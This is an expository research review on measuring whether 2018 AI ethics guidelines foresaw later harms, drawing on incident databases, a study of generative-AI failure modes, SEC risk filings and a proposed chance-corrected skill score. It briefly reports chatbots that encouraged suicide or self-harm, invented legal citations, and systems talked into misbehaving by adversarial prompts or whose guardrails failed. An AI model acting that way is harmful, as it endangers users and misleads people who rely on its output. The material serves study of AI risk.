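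It also matters which version a later writer uses. Corrêa and colleagues describe a sample of 21 documents but give 77% for privacy. Seventeen out of 21 is 81%, and 17 out of 22 is 77%, so they appear to have divided the preprint's count of 17 by the published version's total of 22.

Hagendorff noticed that engineers already had a technical fix, or were working on one, for most of the themes at the top of the table. Companies had toolkits for measuring bias, and researchers had mathematical methods for protecting privacy. If he is right, a high count may reflect what people in 2018 knew how to work on more than what they expected to go wrong. In the preprint, only an AI Now report has a mark for hidden costs. He thinks AI Now did better here because it looked at the labour and natural resources around AI systems instead of treating each system in isolation.

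Only two of the documents contain any technical explanation. Hagendorff also complains that drafters rarely used a more specific term than "AI". This makes a foresight grade of 3 hard to earn, because a drafter who never specifies the kind of system will struggle to explain how it would cause harm. A mark in Hagendorff's table could correspond to a grade of 1, 2 or 3.

### What he found missing

Hagendorff also listed what the drafters had left out. By his account, hardly any of them discussed the political abuse of AI through automated propaganda, bots, fake news, deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video), finely targeted advertising or election fraud. They praised AI as a way to make society more sustainable but said almost nothing about lithium mining, electronic waste, energy use, or the badly paid "clickworkers" who label data and moderate content. None of them mentioned companies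 paying for university research, discussed machine consciousness, or went into detail about where algorithms make better or worse decisions than people. In the preprint's sample, only the Montréal drafters addressed democratic control of AI, and only they forbade using it to impose a way of life on people.

This list of omissions includes robot ethics, including the worry that people who abuse human-like machines may become more violent towards each other. But Hagendorff deliberately excluded guidelines written for robots, so the remaining documents were unlikely to contain much about them. In the published version, he acknowledges that his choice of documents affects which topics seem to be missing. He also separates topics that drafters had no good reason to neglect, such as political abuse and hidden costs, from topics he considered too speculative to blame them for neglecting.

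"Hardly any" also allows for exceptions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report in the sample on how people might abuse the technology, discusses propaganda and faked video at some length. The Montréal clause on propaganda earned a 2, but a single clause in a text of nearly 5,000 words may well fail Hagendorff's paragraph test. He measured how much attention drafters gave a topic, whereas the foresight grade measures the best thing they wrote about it. The grade is therefore usually more generous, and a high one may reflect only a brief passage.

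### The advantage of writing a lot

Hagendorff counted 75 words in Microsoft's principles and 108,092 in the first edition of the IEEE's guidelines. The eight guidelines on AI in healthcare that *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analyses also vary widely in length, from two pages to 114.

Longer documents are more likely to mention a given harm by chance. If drafters had no foresight, and a 2% chance of touching on a particular harm by accident in every thousand words, the chance that a document of *n* thousand words mentioned it at least once would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is under 2% for Google's 882 words, 9% for the Montréal Declaration's 4,754, and 89% for the IEEE's first edition. The IEEE's drafters would appear to have far more foresight than Google's, even though they knew no more.

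Real drafters don't write at random, and those who write a short list presumably include what they think most important, so the effect in Hagendorff's table is milder but still clear. In the published version, the 11 shortest documents are marked for 7.9 themes on average, and the 11 longest for 12.1. The rank correlation between length and number of themes is about 0.6, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The IEEE's first edition has the most themes, with 18 against 14 for the next highest, and Héder cites these numbers in calling it arguably the most comprehensive guideline. It is comprehensive, but it is also more than twice as long as any other document in the sample.

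There are exceptions in both directions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has 34,017 words but only 8 themes, because it covers one subject. The Beijing AI Principles have 766 words and 13 themes, more than the European guidelines have in 16,546 words.

The Beijing result is partly due to Hagendorff's exception for short texts. Microsoft's six themes counted at about a dozen words each, while a dozen words on whistleblowers somewhere in the IEEE's volume would not have counted. Without some such exception, the shortest lists would all have scored zero. But it raises the scores of short documents, so under a single rule the advantage of length would probably be larger than 0.6 suggests.

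Dividing the number of themes by the number of words would not fix this. Microsoft's guidelines, which Hagendorff describes as a short list of keywords, would then score nearly 500 times as high as the IEEE's. It makes more sense to compare documents of similar length and to print the length next to any score. The foresight grades also help a little, since a keyword can get only a 1 however short the document is, but a long document can still collect 2s and 3s simply because of its length.

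### A dispute about existential risk

In the preprint, Hagendorff writes that the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence "or existential threats is not discussed in any of the ethics guidelines", an omission he calls the most striking of all.

The Asilomar Principles are one of his 21 guidelines. One of the principles is that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should be planned for and mitigated in proportion to their expected impact.

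By Hagendorff's own rule, the Asilomar clause on existential risk should count, even though the document gives the subject only one sentence. He could reasonably exclude a single sentence in the IEEE's volume because it is not a discussion, but the Asilomar text consists of 23 principles in 646 words, about 28 words each, and is just the kind of document he made his exception for. He must have applied the exception to it, because he gave it marks for 12 themes and it has no long paragraphs to justify them.

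He could also say that he meant malevolent machines in particular, and the Asilomar clause doesn't mention malevolence. But he wrote "or existential threats".

More likely, nobody coded the theme at all. Hagendorff's table has rows for privacy and whistleblowers, which a sceptical reader can check document by document, but none for existential risk. His claim seems to rest on a general impression from reading many thousands of words, among which a single Asilomar clause is easy to forget. He also thought "real" experts found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd", which may have made the clause easier to overlook.

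The published version omits the flat statement about existential threats. Hagendorff now writes that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence, and counts this among the excusable omissions. He adds that drafters could have considered prohibiting some lines of research, since a good part of the AI community takes the danger seriously. The new claim is also doubtful, because the sample includes OpenAI's Charter, which opens with the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

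By then the original claim had spread to other work. In a text dated February 2024, Corrêa and colleagues cite the lack of discussion of long-term risks, including existential ones, as one of the points from Hagendorff's work that motivated their own. A reader who relied on either text would give the Asilomar drafters a 0 on existential risk.

The Asilomar principles deserve a 2 on the foresight scale because their clause on catastrophic risk names the kind of harm. The grade is based on the best single clause. A sympathetic reader might argue for a 3 by joining this clause to the principle on self-improving systems to get an account of how the catastrophe would happen, but the drafters didn't join them. If coders could combine clauses from different places, longer documents would score higher just because they have more clauses to combine.

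A 0 is the hardest grade to check because there is no sentence to quote, whereas a coder who gives a 2 can quote the clause and let others object. To support a 0, the coder should have a row for the problem before opening the document, search the full text for a list of terms fixed in advance, and publish the list. A second person should then read the same version of the document and try to prove the 0 wrong.

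## Recording what later went wrong

Drafters can describe in detail a harm that never happens, so a foresight grade doesn't show whether a document's predictions came true. To find out what did go wrong, researchers need a list of failures compiled without the old principles in mind. Public incident databases come closest. Researchers mostly use three, which differ considerably in which incidents they accept.

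### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is about eight years old. Anyone can submit a news report, and the editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether every one is true.

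The AIAAIC repository has a wider scope. AIAAIC says it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. People also review its entries.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaves the reviewing to software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes events from Event Registry, a news aggregator. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (cases where harm could plausibly follow but hasn't yet) and unrelated events.

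| Database | What it counts | Who reviews entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near-harms | Human editors | 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Human editors | Over 4,500 reports in 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Language models | About 19,533 entries on 2 December 2026 |

The units in the last column differ. The AIAAIC figure, from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), is a count of reports. The AIID also has more than 5,000 reports (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*), between four and five for each incident.

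The OECD's total is so large partly because its software accepts so much. In early December 2026, the newest entries in the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI might make asset prices collapse and a rating agency's stress test that had led to no downgrades. The software labelled both as hazards, which is consistent with the definition of a hazard. But in May it had labelled a network of wildfire cameras as an incident because, according to the OECD page, the cameras had "directly prevented harm".

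The collections appear to be growing faster. The AIID's editors assigned 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July 2026. At the May to July rate, the total would have passed 1,800 by December. The OECD's monitor grew by a third between 3 May and 2 December 2026, or nearly 700 entries a month. In 2025 it had grown by about 330 a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

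These counts do not show that AI did twice as much harm in 2026. The OECD itself points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that figures for past years also change as editors work through old stories. One AIID entry from 2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

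Entries also differ in scale. The AIID gives one incident number to scammers who used a fake picture of a couple's missing puppy to ask for a vet's fee, and one to the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

### Who gets hurt by generative AI

Most incidents in these databases involve robotaxis, facial recognition or other systems built for one job, so they are of limited use for judging foresight about foundation models. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combines the AIID with the AIAAIC repository and keeps only the 499 incidents where a generative system was at fault. It leaves out the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews the monitor's entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader.

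Two of the researchers coded each incident for the system's type of output, the people harmed, the kind of harm and every failure that contributed to it. They allowed up to two harms and two groups of victims per incident. Their starting categories came from earlier research. They practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met from time to time to settle every disagreement. By the end they had 41 kinds of harm and 14 "failure modes", which are ways that a system, its makers, its users or the society around it bring harm about. These are the nine most common failure modes:

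| Failure mode | Meaning | Incidents (of 499) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Somebody uses the system to hurt others | 198 |
| Problematic data collection and use | Developers take data indiscriminately, often without consent | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Somebody uses AI where others expect human work | 80 |
| Hallucination | The system presents false claims as facts | 56 |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | The system produces gibberish or otherwise fails to do what users expect | 36 |
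| Poor quality training data | The data are biased, lopsided or polluted | 25 |
| Improper use | A user relies on unchecked output for professional work | 23 |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | Somebody talks the system into misbehaving | 19 |
| Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or causes a new problem | 13 |

Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents, and much of it involved deepfakes: fake executives ordering money transfers, fake politicians, and pornographic pictures of real people. Some incidents required two failures. When a lawyer submitted court rulings that a chatbot had invented and the lawyer had not checked, the incident counted under both hallucination and improper use.

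Only one of the 41 harms was missing from the earlier research that Li and colleagues reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", and their example is the magazines that closed their submission pages because machine-written stories had swamped the editors.

Most of the victims had not used the system that hurt them. The most common category of harm was what Li and colleagues call autonomy harms, which include impersonation. In all but one of these cases, the victim was a person or organisation other than the user. When users were harmed, the most common cause was hallucination. Principles that protect people by informing the user are poorly suited to harms that fall on others. For example, telling users that they are talking to a machine does not protect somebody whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video.

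Some of the harm counted in the 499 incidents may not have happened, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't make the consequences clear. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot argued for it, and the coders recorded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Assuming the worst case is a reasonable way to study risk.

Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and, by Li and colleagues' account, found nearly the opposite. The vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. But both teams found that autonomy harms were the most common.

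Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI harms people in different ways from older AI. A study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues offers some support, as it also found that most of the harm fell on people who had not used the generator. But the methods differed too. Velázquez and colleagues had language models do the classifying, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, and the teams may have defined "directly interacting" differently. It is not obvious, for example, whether a man the police arrest because of a facial recognition error has interacted with the software.

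### Half of it on purpose

A better test of that explanation is to follow one database over time, which the MIT AI Incident Tracker makes possible. It uses a language model to assign each incident in the AIID's reports to one of seven risk domains and to judge whether somebody caused the harm intentionally. By November 2026, it had classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

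In the current breakdown of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for the most incidents, followed by failures and limitations of the AI system itself. The Initiative reports that the vast majority of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and that about half of all incidents were intentional. In an earlier version, which covered roughly 1,200 incidents, malicious actors accounted for 35% and system failures for 22%. Among the incidents from 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57%.

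According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that came from a system's lack of ability or reliability fell. Over the same period, systems that generate video, voices or images grew to about half of the reports. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation well, although some of the same trend would appear if editors had become more interested in deepfakes.

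The tracker's accuracy depends on its classifier, and there is still little evidence that the classifier is accurate. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents and then agreed on the correct answers. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those answers. On most of the classifications, several models matched the answers more closely than the reviewers had initially matched each other.

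The standard was low. On the severity of harm, the reviewers' agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Matching the agreed answers is also easier than matching another reviewer. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, they will agree in only 64% to 68% of cases. A model that is right 70% of the time would then beat the standard while being less accurate than either reviewer.

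The models did worst on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human standard on everything. But the team had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test, and it plans to check the result on others.

Such changes can alter the published figures. The tracker's earlier version rated 35% of incidents as "high risk" under the Act, and the current one rates 26%. Both percentages amount to roughly 420 incidents, although the database grew by about 400 between versions. It is unlikely that almost none of the new incidents were high-risk, so the classifier probably now rates some of the old ones differently. The broad ranking of domains is more reliable, because malicious use also came first when Li and colleagues coded incidents by hand.

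### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that an incident count is the product of how much people use the technology (*E*), how much harm each unit of use does (*h*), and the share of that harm that anybody records (*r*). Judging whether a danger was real mainly requires *h*, but the databases give only the product.

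The share *r* depends on a series of filters. If a company's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the case will reach a database only if it passes all of them:

- Attribution. The applicant has to learn that software was involved and that it made a mistake.
- Disclosure. The applicant, the company or a regulator has to make the case public.
- Capture. A journalist has to write about it, and then an editor or a program has to find the article.
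- Scope. The case has to meet the database's definition of an incident.

The effects of the filters multiply. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose one kind of harm passes each of the four filters half the time, and another passes each a tenth of the time. The database would then record one in 16 cases of the first kind and one in 10,000 of the second. If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear 625 times as often.

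AI's role is easy to identify in a deepfake of a prime minister but hard to identify in a rejected application. Li and colleagues expect that students and employees who use AI against the rules often hide it, so the databases probably understate such use. Courts are unusual because judges and opposing lawyers look up the rulings a brief cites. At least nine of the 148 incidents the AIID added from May to July 2026 involve invented or wrong citations in legal cases. Chatbots presumably invent just as much in school essays and office memos, where fewer people check.

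The law does little to make AI incidents public. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law on advanced AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents, and neither requires publication. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incidents to be reported as of May 2026.

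The clearest example of capture comes from Atherton (2026), the AIID's editor. In *AI Incident Roundup*, he describes noticing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, then searching the local press for earlier ones. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents added that quarter come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. They may show how much the editors would find in other small countries if they had time to look.

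*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the AIID against better records. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

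The test is a little unfair, since the AIID's series seems to include crashes outside California and cars with a human driver in charge. The result is still poor for the kind of AI accident that journalists follow most closely. Abraham and colleagues had more success reading the reports than counting them. From the incidents alone, they could tell when Waymo and Cruise brought their cars to California's roads and when Cruise withdrew.

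The AIID's blog stated that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

A database can therefore establish that a harm has happened, which is enough to show that a drafter's warning described a real risk. It is weak evidence of how common the harm is, and weaker evidence that a harm never happened, because a case may be missing only because it failed one of the filters.

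### Harms without a date

The scope filter excludes harms that build up slowly more than any others. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it must be "sudden". People who gradually lose a skill because software does the work, or who come to rely on a chatbot for company, cannot name the day it happened. A data centre uses electricity every day, so no particular day's use makes the news.

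Such harms rarely appear in the counts. Li and colleagues attributed three of their 499 incidents to the resources that generative AI consumes. In an earlier version of the MIT tracker, the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm never had more than three incidents in a year, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Only about 40 of the 988 incidents in an older classification, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, fall in either that domain or the one that includes dependence.

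The databases mostly record dependence when it leads to the worst outcomes, so they won't include somebody who drops their friends to talk to a chatbot every evening. The AIID's additions from May to July 2026 include 11 incidents about chatbots and personal safety, among them suicides, delusions and plans for attacks.

This also limits the finding that most victims are not users. Li and colleagues note that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking would fall largely on users, so their finding may hold only for sudden harms. The same problem puts drafters who worried about slow harms at a disadvantage. The Montréal Declaration scored a 3 for its clause on dependence, but an incident count would support that clause far less than it would support a vague sentence about fraud.

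The OECD's rules are looser, so it records a few slow harms. Its entries from early December 2026 include data centres that displace American farmland, and a lawsuit by parents in eight states who allege that Google's AI tools erode their children's critical thinking. That harm is gradual, but the lawsuit gave it a specific date and news coverage.

### Evidence from outside the databases

Court records can supply more than a date, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which bear on both attribution and disclosure. Artists and writers who object to the use of their work as training data have mostly had to go to court. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, so it is much weaker evidence than a judge's finding. Court records also overrepresent people who can afford a lawyer and countries where suing is common.

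Surveys reach people who never complained. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-cloning fraud by combining a survey of how often people encounter scams with census data on age. Surveys can also ask about dependence, though a person who has lost a skill may be the last to notice. A better way to measure deskilling would be to test people's work without the software, before and after they have used it for a year.

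For some harms, direct measurements make incident reports almost unnecessary. Electricity meters record how much power data centres use, and California's mileage figures show how far self-driving cars travelled. Companies hold similar measurements about chatbots, and publishing even one can greatly change the estimated number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, which described two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The increase comes almost entirely from entries that describe many people at once, one of which relies on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users.

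An elevenfold range is wide, but it is still an estimate. When experts cannot agree on a range, or cannot narrow it to within a factor of a hundred, Mengesha and colleagues give no figure and treat the lack of one as a finding. The same rule suits old principles. If a document warned of a harm that no database would record and nobody has measured, the verdict on that warning should be "unknown".

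## Matching guidelines to incidents and scoring the result

After grading the old documents and sorting the later incidents, researchers still have to decide which warnings match which harms. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, Wei and Zhou (2022) sorted 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mostly from the AIID, into eight kinds of ethical issue. They then compared these issues with the three principles that Jobin and colleagues had found most often in 84 guidelines, and concluded that there was "consistency" between the two.

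| Issue | Times assigned | Principle that Wei and Zhou matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad performance | 48 | Transparency |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | Justice and fairness |
| Physical safety | 32 | Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) |
| Unfair evaluation of people | 22 | None |
| Gender discrimination | 19 | Justice and fairness |
| Privacy | 12 | None |
| Illegal or unethical use | 11 | Transparency |
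| Mental health | 4 | None |

The numbers add up to 186 because one incident could raise several issues.

The sorting was reliable. Two coders worked independently, and their agreement averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They also coded 13 areas of application, and their only bad result was 0.44 for recruitment. One coder had put software that fires employees under recruitment, and the other had put it under supervision. But nobody measured whether two people would match the same incident to the same principle, which takes more judgement than sorting.

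The match on discrimination is fairly convincing. Drafters often named it, and it accounts for 57 of the 186 labels. The matches on avoiding harm and on transparency would have succeeded with almost any set of incidents. An incident is by definition a harm or near-harm, so a principle against doing harm fits all of them. Transparency isn't one of the eight issue categories, but Wei and Zhou treat the lack of it as a cause. They argue that when nobody can explain how a system works, its performance can't be predicted, which leads to bad performance or malicious use. By that reasoning, transparency covers most of what can go wrong with software.

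Wei and Zhou also left out the less common principles, where a mismatch was more likely. Jobin and colleagues found privacy in 56% of the documents they reviewed, but it makes up only 6% of Wei and Zhou's labels. Many of the incidents also happened before the guidelines existed. The yearly count first peaked in 2016, before most of the guidelines appeared, so drafters could have already known about these failures. Wei and Zhou wanted to give developers something more concrete than the guidelines, which they thought were too vague to use. They weren't trying to test the guidelines' foresight.

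A classroom exercise shows how easy it is to match incidents at the level of values. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) assigned one value to each of 31 incidents that students had explored. Safety got 16, fairness 8, autonomy 5, and privacy and transparency 1 each. A document containing only the words "safety" and "fairness" would match 24 of the 31. The paper assigned no incidents to accountability, reasoning that people call for oversight after a harm, so a lack of it can't be the harm itself. Under this method, accountability, one of the most popular principles of 2018, could never match an incident, even if including it was wise.

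### What companies told their investors

The closest thing to a rigorous test uses companies' risk disclosures rather than ethics principles. Companies that sell securities to the public in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had disclosed the risks of their AI systems before those systems harmed anyone.

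For categories, they used a list that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, had built from 74 earlier lists of AI risks. It has 24 types of risk in seven domains. The matching then went as follows:

1. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, and merged records of the same event.
2. They identified the companies that had provided or used each system, and collected 18,229 filings from the 328 companies that report to the SEC.
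3. A language model assigned a risk type to every incident and to every passage in which a company disclosed an AI risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, it agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89).
4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in the filings in force when the harm began, and again in its next filing.

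They could do this for 1,901 incidents. The company disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 45% of them, only after the harm had begun in another 5%, and neither before nor after in the remaining half. The 45% figure is the better measure of foresight.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms that same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet had not disclosed any risk of that type.

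Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the type of risk involved, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false output and security holes. The figure was 2% for social harms, meaning damage to the flow of information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power.

They then repeated the matching with coarser categories. The finest level used the 24 risk types, and the next used the seven domains. At the coarsest level, a company got credit for any incident if it had disclosed any AI harm.

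| Grain | Never disclosed, all incidents | System failures | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Moving from 24 categories to seven barely changes the total, but it makes companies look far better on social harms, so a researcher could flatter them just by choosing the shorter list. The misinformation domain, for example, includes both false chatbot answers and the loss of a shared reality. A company that had warned about false answers therefore also got credit for foreseeing the harm to the Turkish news sites' readers.

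Even the count of 24 types is generous. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models reread 94 of the successful matches, and each judged that the company's passage described the harm in 89. But nearly half of those passages were general. Tesla had written about fatal accidents involving its vehicles before one of its cars, driving on Autopilot, hit five police officers. Microsoft's matching passage for a chatbot that made things up in long conversations was "AI algorithms may be flawed." That sentence would score at most a 2 on the foresight scale, and probably less.

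The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the gap between system failures and social harms. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, and repeated this 1,000 times. With shuffled types, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms in advance. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain the gap. The shuffling also reproduced the overall rate of 45%, but this was almost guaranteed, because each company kept the same collection of risk types for the year and most companies' disclosures don't change much within a year. The test therefore cannot show whether companies did better overall than somebody picking risks at random.

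### Why principles need a different test

An SEC filing is in some ways a better forecast than an ethics principle, because companies have to describe what may go wrong, can be liable for misleading statements, and update the text every year. Principles drafted in 2018 were usually written once, with no legal duty to mention any risks.

The yearly updates make a big difference. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 28% of incidents before 2023 and 57% from 2023 on. Between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% to 57%. Most of the improvement came from companies that added AI risks after the release of ChatGPT, when those risks were widely discussed. Microsoft was an exception. It warned investors in August 2018, two months after Google published its principles, that its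 datasets might "contain biased information" and that AI could cause controversy over privacy and employment.

The filings are a poor guide to what drafters of principles would have foreseen, because companies need to disclose a harm to the public only if it might cost them money. Google's principles promised AI that would "be socially beneficial", yet Alphabet had disclosed none of its social harms in advance. Drafters who wrote for the public may have anticipated these harms much better than the filings did, though they may have missed more technical faults.

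Some companies also disclose risks they don't particularly face. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity, where companies' warnings were somewhat associated with later breaches before the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Afterward, companies disclosed the risk regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened. Ethics principles have the same weakness if their drafters copy a standard list of values from each other.

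Finally, their method works only when there is a company to hold responsible. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those they could match, mostly because the records often named no company. Principles usually apply to everyone, so researchers can compare them with all the incidents.

### Coverage, chance and skill

To score a principle set, a researcher must first sort the document and the incidents into the same categories. This is feasible on a large scale. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored over 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on each of the same 24 risk types. But that project counts coverage as good only if a document refers to a risk clearly and specifically and describes it in several sentences. Nearly all of the short Asilomar principles would fail that test. For short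 texts, it is fairer to count a category as named if the document scores at least 2 on the foresight scale.

Coverage is then the share of later incidents that fall under a category the document had named. Longer lists tend to score higher by chance, so the measure needs a correction. If a document's drafters had picked *k* of *n* categories at random, each incident would have a *k*/*n* probability of being covered. The expected coverage is therefore *k*/*n*, even if some categories contain far more incidents than others. The 74 lists that Slattery and colleagues reviewed name 8 of the 24 risk types on average, but they range from 1 to 20, so their chance baselines would range from 4% to 83%.

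The skill score measures how far a document did better than this baseline:

skill = (coverage − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 1 means the document covered everything, 0 means it did as well as random picking, and a negative score means it did worse. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between coders for chance in the same way.

The incidents that Li and colleagues coded are good material for an example. They assigned 557 labels from 14 failure modes to their 499 incidents involving generative AI. Four invented documents would score as follows:

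| What the document warned of | Labels covered | Coverage | Chance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 36% | 7% | 0.31 |
| Biased data, opacity about what a system can do, weakness against adversarial prompts, failing guardrails | 60 | 11% | 29% | −0.25 |
| Malicious use, problematic data collection, undisclosed use, hallucination | 420 | 75% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Everything except failures of common sense | 555 | 99.6% | 93% | 0.95 |

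The document with only one warning does much better than the one with four. The four warnings cover bias, openness, security and safety, which were all popular subjects in 2018, but together they account for about a ninth of the labels.

The second document's low skill score could be due to chance. Of the 1,001 ways to choose four failure modes from 14, 131 cover 60 labels or fewer, so about one random list in eight would do as badly. The score also depends heavily on whether the list includes malicious use. Random lists of four that include it cover 50% of the labels on average, and those that leave it out cover 20%. A single document's skill score is therefore weak evidence, and a group of independently written documents is needed to show a pattern.

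The last document names all but one of the 14 failure modes and still gets an excellent score, because the one it omits has only two labels. If it had omitted malicious use instead, its skill would have been about −4. With very long lists, the score depends almost entirely on the few omissions, and if a document names all 14, the score is undefined (0 divided by 0). It makes sense to print *k* next to the score and to ignore the score when *k* is close to *n*.

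The example counts labels, but coverage should count incidents. By incidents, malicious use covers 198 of 499, or 40%. The second document covers at most 12%, and less if some of its labels belong to the same incident. Researchers with the full data also have to decide how to treat incidents with two labels, such as the lawyers' unchecked citations. Giving full credit to a document that covers only one of the two failures seems reasonable, because preventing either would have prevented the harm. But that raises the chance baseline above *k*/*n*, because a random list has two chances to cover an incident with two labels.

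Even when corrected for chance, a document's score depends on how broad the categories are. With 14 failure modes, a document that warned only about professionals who rely on unchecked output would cover 23 labels, or 4%, and have a skill of −0.03. Li and colleagues also group the failure modes by the stage at which they arise: design, development, release or use. With these four categories, the same warning would count as "use" and get credit for every deepfake scam in the data, which would raise the document's coverage to 56% and its skill to 0.41.

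The *k*/*n* baseline is also rather easy to beat, since it assumes that drafters knew nothing. A drafter in 2018 could have copied the most common kinds of failure from the news. A tougher baseline would be a list of those failures, drawn from the incidents already on record when the document was written. Judging roughly from Wei and Zhou's table, that list would have contained bad performance, racial discrimination and injuries. A document shows foresight in the ordinary sense only if it does better than that list.

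### Counts are not severity

Coverage gives a fake advertisement the same weight as a death. Abraham and colleagues point out that incident databases don't by themselves measure risk, which combines likelihood and severity. A drafter who warned only about one rare disaster would score very low before it happened and not much higher afterwards, because the disaster would add a single incident to the count.

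Weighting the incidents by severity can reverse a result. If each of the 13 guardrail failures had done as much harm as 20 other incidents, the document that warned of bias, opacity, adversarial prompts and guardrails would cover 38% of the total instead of 11%, raising its skill from −0.25 to 0.13. But nobody has good weights. The two experts who tested the MIT tracker's classifications barely agreed on severity, and Slattery and colleagues did not record it for the risks in their repository. Li and colleagues did use severity when an incident involved more than two harms, keeping only the two most severe. For now, it is better to report coverage as a count and to list any deaths or very large losses separately, noting whether the document had foreseen them.

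### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who grades a 2018 document today knows what happened next, and that knowledge affects judgement in ways people don't notice. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students weren't told the outcome. Others read a final sentence that said which of the four had happened, and for most of these groups that sentence was false.

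Learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who weren't told the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%.

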